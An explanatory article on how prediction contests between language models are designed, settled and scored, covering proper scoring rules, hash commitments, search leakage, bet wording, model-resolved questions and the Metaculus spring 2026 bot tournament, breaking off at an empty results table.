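# Prediction contests and bets between language models: design, settlement and scoring

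## What a prediction contest between language models consists of

In a prediction contest between language models, two or more models each put a probability on a future event, and the organiser scores the probabilities once the outcome is known. People have long held such contests on elections and football. Researchers adopted the format for models partly because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. On a test with fixed questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory alone if the test has found its way into the model's training data.

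*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, an ongoing contest that illustrates the steps in order. The organiser first chooses the questions. Prophet Arena takes them from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, and splits a broad question ("Who will win the 2025-26 NBA Championship?") into a yes-or-no question for each team. Each question has resolution criteria, which are the written conditions, source and date that settle it. The organiser then decides what information the models may use. In Prophet Arena, a single search program collects recent news, adds the current Kalshi prices and gives every model the same file, so that differences between forecasts cannot come from some models searching better than others. Each model then returns its forecast, a probability between 0 and 1, with a short written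 reason.

The organiser then records the probability in a form that nobody can change afterwards, a step called the commitment. After the event, a resolver (a person, a body or a program) applies the criteria to decide what happened. If no source can settle the question, the resolver annuls it, which cancels it for everyone. A formula scores each forecast against the outcome, and the average score over many questions determines each model's rank. Yang and colleagues ranked 23 models on 72,136 yes-or-no questions from 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were sports, but Yang and colleagues report that the pattern of results held when they rebalanced the categories.

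### Turning a probability into a score

The most obvious scoring formula, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, is a bad one because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting platform, illustrates this with a die. The chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80.

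A proper scoring rule is a formula under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Write q for the true probability and p for the reported one. The expected Brier score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

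The second term does not depend on the report, and the square has its minimum of zero when p equals q. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give this proof in *Foresight Arena*, their design for a contest that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite.

The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

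Take two models and one question. Model A's forecast is 70%, model B's is 40%.

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Model B (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Better score | A, by 0.27 | B, by 0.33 | A, by 0.56 | B, by 0.69 |

The bottom row holds the head-to-head scores, the differences between the two models' scores on the same question. A single question gives very little information, since the winner is whichever model gave the actual outcome a higher probability. If the true probability is 70%, B still wins three times in ten. The two-line proof shows that over many questions like this one, A has the better average Brier score if the events happen more than 55% of the time (the midpoint between the forecasts), and B does if they happen less often. If the true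 probability is 70%, A's average lead is 0.09, the square of B's 30-point error.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive a formula for how many questions it takes to distinguish such a lead from luck, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. For the 70/40 example, with A right every time, the formula gives 58 questions. Real gaps are much smaller. For a forecaster who typically differs from the market price by 15 points and beats it by 0.02 on the Brier score, the formula gives about 350 questions, and for a lead of 0.01 it gives about 1,400. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true of ten questions about the same election.

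The log score and the Brier score treat forecasts near certainty very differently. Metaculus compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. If the event happens, the bolder forecast gains 0.009 on the log score. If it doesn't, the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, because no Brier score on a yes-or-no question can exceed 1. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, which MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares to a gambler staking the whole bank on the wrong outcome. By MacKay's formulas, the log score also penalises a small error on a 1% event about 25 times as heavily as an equally large error on a 50% event, whereas the Brier score penalises both equally. In practice, organisers limit the penalty by restricting forecasts. Metaculus, for example, accepts only those from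 0.1% to 99.9%.

The best scoring rule depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who insures against rare disasters needs to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance, but the Brier score barely differs between the two. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions on rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but clueless on the coin flips averages 0.125. A forecaster who is clueless on the rare events but modestly good on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, because lower Brier scores are better.

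Organisers often also report calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is worth knowing but is a poor way to rank models by itself, as Paleka and colleagues show with the example of a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest is worse calibrated on that set. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster higher, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

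Counting correct calls is even worse. Yang and colleagues imagine an event with a true probability of 60%. One forecaster reports 60% and another reports 100%. Both call it correctly 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

### Commitment, step by step

These formulas are useful only if forecasters can't copy a rival's number before the outcome is known or change their own afterward. Contests guard against both with a sequence of steps.

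1. The organiser sets one deadline for all. ForecastBench, a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, releases 500 questions at midnight UTC and accepts forecasts until 23:59:59 the same day, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A later forecast has the benefit of later news. Yang and colleagues found that forecasts generally improved as resolution approached, and they threw out all those from the last three hours.
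2. Entries stay hidden until the deadline. Metaculus hides the crowd's combined forecast for an opening period on many tournament questions, because copying it would earn a decent score.
3. Someone other than the entrant stamps the entry with a time and keeps a copy. ForecastBench publishes every set of forecasts after one day, begins to resolve them after 14 and ranks the model after 50, so any outsider who downloads the file early can check it against the final scores.
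4. If the entrants do not trust the organiser to keep the entries secret or unchanged, they publish a hash and open it later.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text or find another text that produces it. In Foresight Arena, the entrant combines the round number, the list of forecasts and a long random number called the salt, then publishes only the hash of the combination. After the deadline, the entrant reveals the forecasts and the salt. The contest's software recomputes the hash and accepts the forecasts only if it matches the published one.

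The scheme needs the salt to keep entries secret. If model A's entry on our question were just a whole percentage, a rival could hash all 101 possible entries and see which one matched.

A hash proves that an entry existed before the deadline, but not that it was the entrant's only one. An entrant could publish one hash for 70% and another for 30%, then reveal whichever suits the outcome. The organiser therefore has to accept only one commitment from each entrant and require the entrant to reveal the forecast before the result is known. Foresight Arena takes entries through a relay service that allows one commitment per agent per round, but anyone with a blockchain address can register an agent, so the limit seems to apply to addresses more than to people. The rules of Metaculus's *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow one prize-eligible bot per user, forbid having a human in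 the loop, and let staff inspect the code.

MacKay would also collect the forecasts for all questions before the first one resolves, because entrants who can see the standings start to take them into account when forecasting.

### What is different when the forecasters are models

A person who enters a tournament usually makes one forecast at a time, but a developer can put the same question to a model a hundred times and get a spread of answers. Suppose three runs of model A return 60%, 70% and 80%. If the developer waits for the outcome and submits the best run, A's Brier score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The 70% run would have scored 0.09 or 0.49.

 

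The size of the problem varies. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) gave a model each of 6,075 survey responses three times. Differences between the responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the forecasts, and differences between repeated calls accounted for the rest. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran reasoning tasks 30 times each and found that models' results overlapped so much that comparing a single run of each could reverse their ranking. Choosing among configurations also inflates a model's score. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), a set of coding exercises, the best of seven configurations beat the average one by up to 5.8 percentage points. Entrants can address these problems by logging every run and committing before the deadline to the one that counts. They can also use an average if they announce it in advance.

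The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and an alias can later point to a different model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the short name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot, while each name from the 4.6 generation onwards refers to one fixed version. Organizers of a contest that lasts months should therefore record the exact model version, the prompt and the search tools. Even with these recorded, answers can vary between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a fixed model acting as a judge, with deliberate randomness switched off, varied enough between runs to reverse close verdicts.

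Search causes the most trouble because it can reveal the answers to questions about past events. Researchers often use such questions, a method called backtesting, because waiting for new events takes months. They restrict the model's search to pages from before a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collecting 38,879 pages through Google's date filter for 393 resolved Metaculus questions. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% with DuckDuckGo. One such page was a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Another was an old article with a recent headline in the sidebar.

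Leaks had a large effect on scores. On 93 questions, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than answering 50% every time, while one that read strongly leaking pages scored 0.108. The questions were chosen because an answer had leaked, so the gap overstates what an average backtest would show. The same model also made the forecasts and detected the leaks. Still, a gap of that size would be much larger than any difference between two good models.

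Answers can leak even when a model can't search. Its training data may run past its official cutoff, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date is unreliable. A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", as someone might have asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester already knows the answer in 2025, it must be no.

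Some methods partly fix leakage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four filters, one of which blocks the pages of the prediction market that settles the question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to estimate how much leakage raises a score and to adjust for it. Asking only about events that have not happened yet avoids the problem altogether.

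Even when questions are about the future, models can still search for other people's forecasts. If models A and B both look up a market price of 55% and repeat it, they tie, and the contest has measured only their ability to look up a price. Keeping entries hidden stops the models from copying each other's forecasts. For public prices, Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast. An organiser who does this may as well show the price to every model.

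### By score, against the market, or against each other

The simplest way to compare A and B is by score, as in the table above. This requires no market or money, and every question counts, including those on which A and B nearly agree. When there are more entrants, Metaculus uses a peer score, which compares each entrant's log score with the average of the others' log scores.

A second method has each model bet against a market price. Yang and colleagues stake one dollar per question on whichever side looks better value given the model's forecast. If Yes costs 50 cents, A, at 70%, buys Yes and B, at 40%, buys No, and one of them doubles its dollar. If Yes costs 80 cents, both forecasts are below the market price, so both models buy No at 20 cents and earn the same amount whatever the outcome, even though their forecasts are 30 points apart.

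So the two methods can produce different rankings. Among the five models that Yang and colleagues single out, Grok-4 came second on the Brier score and fourth on market return, albeit with wide margins of error. GPT-5 led on both and still got back only 94 cents for each dollar staked. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to profit as a measure of forecasting because it mixes in timing and the size of the bets. They keep the price and drop the money, subtracting the model's Brier score from the one that the market price would have earned. At a price of 50%, if the event happens, A scores +0.16 and B −0.11, which is the same gap of 0.27 as before. (The leaderboard in their paper comes from a simulation, so it is no evidence about actual models.)

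Finally, A and B can bet against each other. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if the event happens. It is worth 70 cents by A's forecast and 40 cents by B's, so if A buys it from B at any price in between, each has a positive expected profit by its own forecast. This doesn't require an outside market, but the two sides must agree on a price and a stake, and whatever one wins is paid by the other.

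## Wording a bet so that it can be settled: a growth bet and 1,499 machine-written questions

Two sides that have agreed on a price and a stake can still disagree about what they bet on. By the time a bet is due, each side knows which reading of the wording would make it win, so each has a reason to argue over any ambiguous word. People have been making such bets for longer than models have, and most of what they learned about wording also applies to bets between models.

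### The growth bet, clause by clause

On 15 and 16 August 2026, five people on X agreed to bet on whether AI will soon cause explosive growth in the US economy. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, bet that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll, with Andrew Ho, bet that it won't. They set out the terms in a short document, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

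"Explosive growth" is vague, so the parties replaced it with a number. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person (output per head, adjusted for inflation) is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarter on record as of one year earlier. In a steadily growing economy, that peak is the same quarter of the previous year. After a recession it can be an earlier, higher quarter, which prevents a mere recovery from winning the bet. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown 17.6% over the year but would be no higher than its peak.

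**Data series.** The parties named a single series, A939RX, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so the loser can't appeal to another measure of growth. The series measures output per person, so population growth alone can't win the bet. Under another clause, the bet will still count only humans if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. Otherwise, counting many AI systems as people could lower output per person even as total output rose sharply.

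**Closing date.** The last quarter that counts is the fourth of 2033, but BEA won't publish the figure for it until early 2034. The terms therefore distinguish the end of that quarter from the publication date, and the side betting against fast growth can win only once the figure is out. If BEA reports a qualifying quarter sooner, the bet settles at once.

**Close calls and revisions.** BEA revises its estimate of each quarter's growth as more data come in, so the figure could be 15.1% one month and 14.9% the next. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties use BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. The rule slightly favors the side betting on high growth. That side wins immediately if a first estimate is 15.6%, even if BEA later cuts it to 14.9%. If the first estimate for an early quarter is 14.4%, they haven't lost, because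 a later release could still raise it past 15.5%. This probably matters little, since a quarter anywhere near 15% would be extraordinary.

A neutral **arbiter** decides the bet if the result is disputed or ambiguous, for example because BEA drops the series. This is the weakest clause because the parties have left the choice of arbiter for later. Once they are in a dispute, each side will judge a candidate by how that person is likely to rule, and the bet will be deadlocked if the two sides can't agree on someone.

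**Stakes.** The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000. At 4:1, a bettor breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%, so the odds suggest that the fast-growth side put its chance above roughly 20% and the other side put it below. The parties split the total into three bets between pairs of people, so it is clear who owes whom. They also linked the amounts to consumer prices so that seven years of inflation won't reduce the real value of the debt. Nobody has to set money aside in advance, so the winners' only protection against a loser who won't pay is the loser's concern for their reputation.

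Growth of 15% from any cause would win the bet, even though the document's title mentions AI. Leaving AI out of the test makes the bet possible to settle, because no statistical office publishes how much growth AI caused.

### A bet with two undefined words

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells. The question was whether "by the end of 2021" any restaurant "regularly sells" a dish made mainly from such meat for less than $100.

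The price was easy to check. According to *cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), a private members' club in Singapore called 1880 began selling chicken nuggets made of about 70% cultured meat on 19 December 2020, for about $17. But the club later took them off the menu because of production delays. At one point it offered about ten takeaway portions a week, on Thursdays, and a volunteer tried twice to order some without success.

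A bet on whether cultured meat would be sold regularly in a restaurant by the end of 2021 was hard to settle because its terms were ambiguous. It was unclear whether a private members' club was a restaurant, or whether ten takeaway portions a week counted as "regularly". "By the end of 2021" could mean that the sales had to be going on at the end of the year or only at some point before it. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away, which raised the question of what counts as selling. The bet needed an arbiter, who gave a decision but remained unsure it was right.

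Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), a forecasting question on nearly the same subject, was easier to settle. It resolved Yes on the day of the first sale, because "serving" can happen once. The 2016 bet used the word "regularly" without giving a period or a frequency.

### A checklist, and a vague claim rewritten

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* cover most of these problems. One guideline is a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant looking into the future could tell you definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what you mean. Together, the guidelines and the two bets give a checklist.

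1. Replace adjectives with numbers, and make clear whether hitting the threshold exactly is enough.
2. Define each noun and verb that a loser could reread, such as "restaurant" or "sells".
3. Name the source down to the table or series, and check that it exists and that the resolver will have access to it.
4. Give a start date and an end date with a time zone, and a separate date by which the source must have published.
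5. Decide which version of the data counts if the source revises it.
6. Look for ways to meet the wording without the thing you care about, such as a rebound from a recession, and for ways to miss the wording when the thing has happened.
7. Add a fallback source, and decide what happens if that fails too.
8. Choose the resolver before anyone forecasts, and keep the job small. Metaculus turns down most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.
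9. Make sure that no contestant can cheaply change the outcome. In a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, someone reportedly tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets, which lowered the count.

Take the claim "AI will soon put programmers out of work." A version that two models could bet on might look like this:

> The number of employed software developers in the United States, as an annual average for 2028, will be at least 20% lower than for 2024. The figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics household survey's table of employment by detailed occupation, as first published for each year. If the Bureau has redefined the occupation, the resolver uses a comparable figure from the Bureau itself. If the Bureau has published none by 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2029, the bet is void and each side gets its stake back. The resolver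 is a person both sides name today.

The new wording replaces "soon" with 2028 and "out of work" with a fall in the number of jobs. The unemployment rate would have been a worse measure, because a developer who gives up and becomes a teacher isn't unemployed. The base year is 2024 because a government shutdown left a gap in the 2025 survey. The wording no longer mentions AI, for the same reason as in the growth bet.

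This bet covers only a small part of the original claim. Metaculus recommends asking several specific questions when one can't cover the theme. A second bet on developers' wages and a third on job advertisements would cover more of the claim than a longer definition of "out of work" would.

### Letting models write and resolve the questions

Writing one such question by hand is manageable, but a contest between two good models needs hundreds or thousands because the gaps between them are so small. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company FutureSearch had models write the questions.

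The question-writing process started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus a set of revenue forecasts for large US companies. For each text, a model with web search proposed up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in all. In earlier trials, models without search had asked about events that couldn't happen, such as a 2025 space mission that had already been moved to 2026. A second model turned each rough question into a full one with definitions, dates and a source.

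Separate model calls then rated whether research would help answer each question, whether its wording was unambiguous, and whether a model would be able to resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three were kept. After a check for duplicates, 1,499 remained, about one in nine of the original questions, all due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt, looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided those. In total, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No, and the system annulled 5.

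To find out how often this went wrong, Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve a random 100 of the questions by hand. The expert disagreed with the system on 4. The system had given the wrong answer to two of these and had answered two that it should have annulled. The expert would have annulled 3 of the 100, including one that the system had also annulled. One of the three depended on data that wasn't collected because of a government shutdown, and the other two relied on sources that didn't publish the figure in question, a problem covered by the third item on the checklist.

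From these counts, the paper estimates that 4.9% of resolutions are wrong (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (1.1% to 8.4%). The estimates are slightly above 4% and 3% because the calculation starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely, which turns 4 in 100 into 5 in 102. The paper compares the annulment rate favourably with Metaculus's historical rate of about 8%, but 8% is inside the interval, and Metaculus also hosts questions that run for years and so have more time to become unresolvable. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the machine-written questions rated 12 of them, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The questions are probably about as good as those that people write, but showing that they are better would require a larger sample.

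It is clearer that the system annulled too few questions. Even the low end of the interval, 1.1% of 1,499 questions, is 16, and the system annulled 5. All 5 annulments came from Opus 4.5, which saw only the disputed questions. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's tendency to accept a search snippet at face value without checking whether the criteria allow that source. Their prompt probably contributed too. The printed version tells the agent to resolve the question "to YES or NO" and mentions annulment only in passing, when asking for an argument that would convince a losing bettor and when asking for possible weaknesses. An organiser who wants a model to annul broken questions should probably start by offering annulment as a third answer.

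The hardest questions for the agents were about obscure things that might not have happened. One was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got the answer wrong because they were looking for a news story that nobody had written. The official list is in a database, and agents had trouble with pages where they had to fill in a form or click a button.

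Still, the alternative is slow. With AI assistance, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

### What a 5% error rate does to forecasts

A proper scoring rule rewards the true probability of whatever the resolver records. If the resolver sometimes errs, this is no longer the probability of the event. Let p be the probability that the event happens and e the chance that the resolver records the opposite of what happened. The probability that the record will be Yes is then

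q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If a forecaster is 99% sure of an outcome and the resolver has a 5% error rate, the probability that the question resolves that way is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941, so the best report is about 94%. Reporting 99% instead adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier loss, which hardly matters. It adds about 0.057 to the expected log loss, because the log score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that the resolver wrongly marks as misses.

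Under the log score, when the resolver makes mistakes, a model that states its real belief scores worse on average than one that has learned to avoid extreme probabilities. A reader who knows the resolver's error rate e can recover the belief from the reported probability q as (q − e)/(1 − 2e), but only if the model adjusted for the errors, and the reader can't tell that from q alone.

The 5% error rate is probably too high here. Only two of the four errors were reversed answers, and with a 2% error rate, the best report for a forecaster who is 99% sure is 97%. The errors also cluster on obscure questions, so it would be a mistake to apply the same correction to every forecast. A forecaster who is 99% sure that a famous politician will still be in office next month has little reason to lower that number, because the resolver is unlikely to get that question wrong.

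Errors in settling questions also shrink the differences between contestants. Models A and B forecast 70% and 40% on events that happen 70% of the time. With a perfect resolver, A leads by 0.09 on the Brier score on average. With a 5% error rate, 68% of the questions are recorded as Yes on average, and A's lead falls to 0.078. A still wins on average, but it takes more questions to show that A is better.

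### When the wording and the purpose part

Even a resolver that makes no errors has to choose between following a question's written rules and following what actually happened. The exchange Tradesports ran a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source. North Korea launched the missile, the Department declined to confirm the details, and the exchange settled the market as No.

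People who had bet on Yes were understandably annoyed, and arguably the resolver should have followed the intent of the question, which was to find out about missiles. The Department was only a means of checking. The longer a question runs, the more likely it is that something its writers didn't foresee will happen. Polymarket, a large exchange for bets on events, officially allows intent to be considered. Disputes there go to a vote among holders of a crypto token, and Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, describes how voters consider the "spirit of the market". For example, if the question is whether someone ate a sandwich, a hot dog doesn't count, even though it might fit a dictionary definition.

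People disagree about the spirit of a rule, usually in line with their bets. Polymarket Guide itself criticizes inconsistent rulings. The rules for a motor race in Detroit and for a New York primary both allowed settlement on a consensus of credible reporting, but voters insisted on official confirmation for the race and accepted the consensus for the primary. With a strict reading, traders at least know what they are buying. For example, Polymarket's markets on executive orders resolve No if the order isn't in the official register by noon the next day, even if the president has signed it. That is a strange result if you care about executive orders, but traders could read the rule beforehand and price it in.

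A common compromise is to follow the wording where it is clear and the intent where it isn't. This helps less than it seems to, because bettors often disagree about whether the wording is clear.

For contests between models, the case for settling questions by the letter seems stronger to me than the case for settling them by intent. Both models get the same text. If the resolver goes by intent, each model also has to predict how the resolver will think, and a model that thinks like the resolver gets an advantage unrelated to the event. The drawback of going by the letter is that some questions will test attention to fine print. If model B had given the missile market 30% because the Department rarely confirms such things, it would have beaten a model A that was right about the missile. An organiser who dislikes that can add a sentence to the question stating its purpose, to be used only if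 the criteria don't give an answer. Bosse and colleagues also chose the letter and told their resolver to be "extremely literal".

Resolving a bet literally doesn't help if its criteria measure the wrong thing. The growth bet is worded excellently, but GDP may be the wrong measure. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that the link between GDP and prosperity is weak when technology could take very different paths, so we should often hope for whichever of two possible futures has slower GDP growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but that growth of 4–5% a year is a much more reasonable baseline than 10% or more. On their view, Moll, who is one of the bettors, could win even if AI does everything its enthusiasts expect.

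One remedy is to add a second indicator. In an earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, quoted in *Explosive Growth Bet*, the condition is that either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. A boom missing from the output figures might still show up in energy use. But each added indicator also gives one side another way to win, so the odds have to change.

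### Should a contestant's own model family resolve?

In the FutureSearch study, three quarters of the agents that resolved questions ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also came first among the forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5 in second place. Even without cheating, a model that misreads a question when it forecasts may misread it the same way when it resolves, and then mark its own mistake as correct.

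If the resolver recorded a wrong answer and Gemini's forecast was 20 percentage points closer to it than GPT-5's, the error would shift the difference between their Brier scores on that question by 0.4 in Gemini's favour. Gemini led by about 22 Brier points in total over 1,499 questions, so it would take around 56 such errors to produce the whole lead. The human check suggests that about 30 answers in the whole set are reversed, and some of those presumably hurt Gemini. Shared mistakes may have padded the lead but are unlikely to explain all of it, though they could easily have explained an average gap of 0.003 per question.

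There is a case for using the strongest model available as the resolver, even if it is also a contestant, because resolvers differ a lot in quality. When a question depended on what a government web page had listed between October and December, Gemini 3 Pro based its answer on a recent date on the current page. Opus 4.5 either treated the answer as unverifiable or, with a different prompt, found archived copies of the page from the right weeks. A weak but neutral resolver would add its own errors, and if every major developer has entered the contest, there may be no strong neutral model left to use.

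Copies of one model are poor checks on each other. The two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. When Opus 4.5 reviewed the disagreements, it overruled the Gemini majority in about a quarter of the cases that had one. It did not review the other 1,368 questions, on which the Gemini agents were unanimous, so any mistake all three made there remained in the scores.

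If only two models are competing, the organiser can use agents from other developers to resolve the questions. In a larger field, I would have agents from at least two families resolve every question, not just the disputed ones, without seeing the forecasts. I would send every disagreement to a person, which would take about 28 hours of work for FutureSearch's 131 disputes at 13 minutes each. The same person should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers, because mistakes that all the agents share won't show up as disagreements.

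## Scoring each forecaster against the others: the Metaculus bot tournament of spring 2026

In a contest with hundreds of questions, few entrants answer every one, and some questions are much harder than others, so comparing average scores is unfair to those who answered the hard ones. Metaculus therefore scores each forecaster against the others on the same question. Its spring 2026 tournament was for bots, programs that forecast with language models and no human help. The tournament is a useful case because Metaculus published the results with margins of error and described several ways the scoring went wrong.

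### How the tournament ran

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) is the organiser's account of the tournament. From January to April, 111 bots from outside developers competed for $50,000, alongside 65 that Metaculus ran itself. The bots faced 327 questions, but Metaculus annulled 30, leaving 297 that counted. A little over half were yes-or-no questions. Most of the rest asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and some were multiple choice.

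A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. The short window meant that all the bots had nearly the same news, and a developer would have had to work through the night to adjust the forecasts by hand. Metaculus hid the forecasts and scored the one each bot had in place when the question closed.

Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answered about a third of the same questions in a separate, private tournament. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots could not see the forecasts or the discussion.

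The 65 house bots used the same prompt of about 30 lines, and most differed only in their model. A typical house bot collected news through a search service, ran the prompt five times and submitted a combination of the five answers. Metaculus left these bots unchanged all season, whereas outside developers could switch to a newer model at any time. The house bots therefore provide a better comparison of models than the open leaderboard, which compares whole systems, including the skill of the people who built them.

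### From the log score to the peer score

Metaculus's head-to-head score is the difference between two forecasters' log scores, multiplied by 100. If one forecaster gave probability a to what happened and the other gave it b, the first scores

100 × (ln a − ln b) = 100 × ln(a/b).

Suppose model A forecasts 70% and model B forecasts 40%. A scores 100 × ln(0.70/0.40) = +56 if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.30/0.60) = −69 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, A's expected score is 0.7 × 56 − 0.3 × 69, or about 18 points.

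The peer score extends this to any number of entrants by averaging a forecaster's head-to-head scores against all the others. If a model C joins with a forecast of 55% and the event happens, A beats B by 56 points and C by 24, so A's peer score is the average of the two, 40. C gets +4 and B gets −44. Peer scores always add up to zero, because every point one entrant wins from another is a point the other loses.

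Subtracting scores removes the difficulty of the question. If the true probability of an event is q, a forecaster who reports p has an expected log score of

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Even a perfect forecaster, who reports q, loses points here because the outcome is uncertain. The loss is 69 points on a coin flip (on the scale that multiplies by 100) and averages about 6 on an event with a 1% chance. Everyone who answers the question bears this loss, so subtracting one score from another cancels it and leaves only how much closer one forecaster was to q than the other.

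In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain illustrates the effect with questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?", on which everyone forecasts 99.9%. In the example, a forecaster has answered 30 ordinary questions and the organiser adds five of these. The forecaster's total rises from 1,200 to 1,700 under a score that compares forecasts with a coin flip, but their total peer score stays at 600.

The drawback is that a peer score depends on the competition. On Metaculus's main site, the crowd's combined forecast averages 14.8 against individual users, which is very good. A bot that averages 14.8 against other bots may be better or worse than that crowd.

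### Missed questions, and contests with no questions in common

A missed question scores 0 under the peer system, the same as an average forecast, so skipping questions helps a bad forecaster and hurts a good one. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score so that none can win through a lucky streak on a few questions. The bot futuresearch had an average good enough for the top five but answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut both averaged about 18.3 points, but Atlas came second and Chestnut fifth. Their totals imply that Atlas answered 290 questions and Chestnut 228.

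Prize money is proportional to the square of the total, which makes absence more expensive. A forecaster who joins halfway through and earns half the points gets a quarter of the prize. (Rules that favour the top places can also tempt entrants to shade their forecasts, the subject of a later section.)

Peer scores only work when entrants answer the same questions at about the same time. ForecastBench compares models released years apart, so it instead uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Half of the score comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the market's own Brier score measures how hard each question was. The other half comes from questions that a program generates from data series, such as whether an inflation rate will have risen by a given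 date. For these, a statistical model estimates one number for each forecaster and one for each question, so that the sums of the two best fit the Brier scores.

This method can compare forecasters who have no question in common. Suppose X and Y both answer question 1, and Y's Brier score is 0.05 worse than X's. Y and Z both answer question 2, and Z's score is 0.05 better than Y's. The method then rates X and Z as equal. Two questions would be very weak evidence for that conclusion. Thousands of questions provide stronger evidence, but errors still add up across the linked comparisons. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) to whom they compared it.

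### Which models did best

For the house bots, Metaculus calculated peer scores against the other house bots only. These were the top six:

| Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
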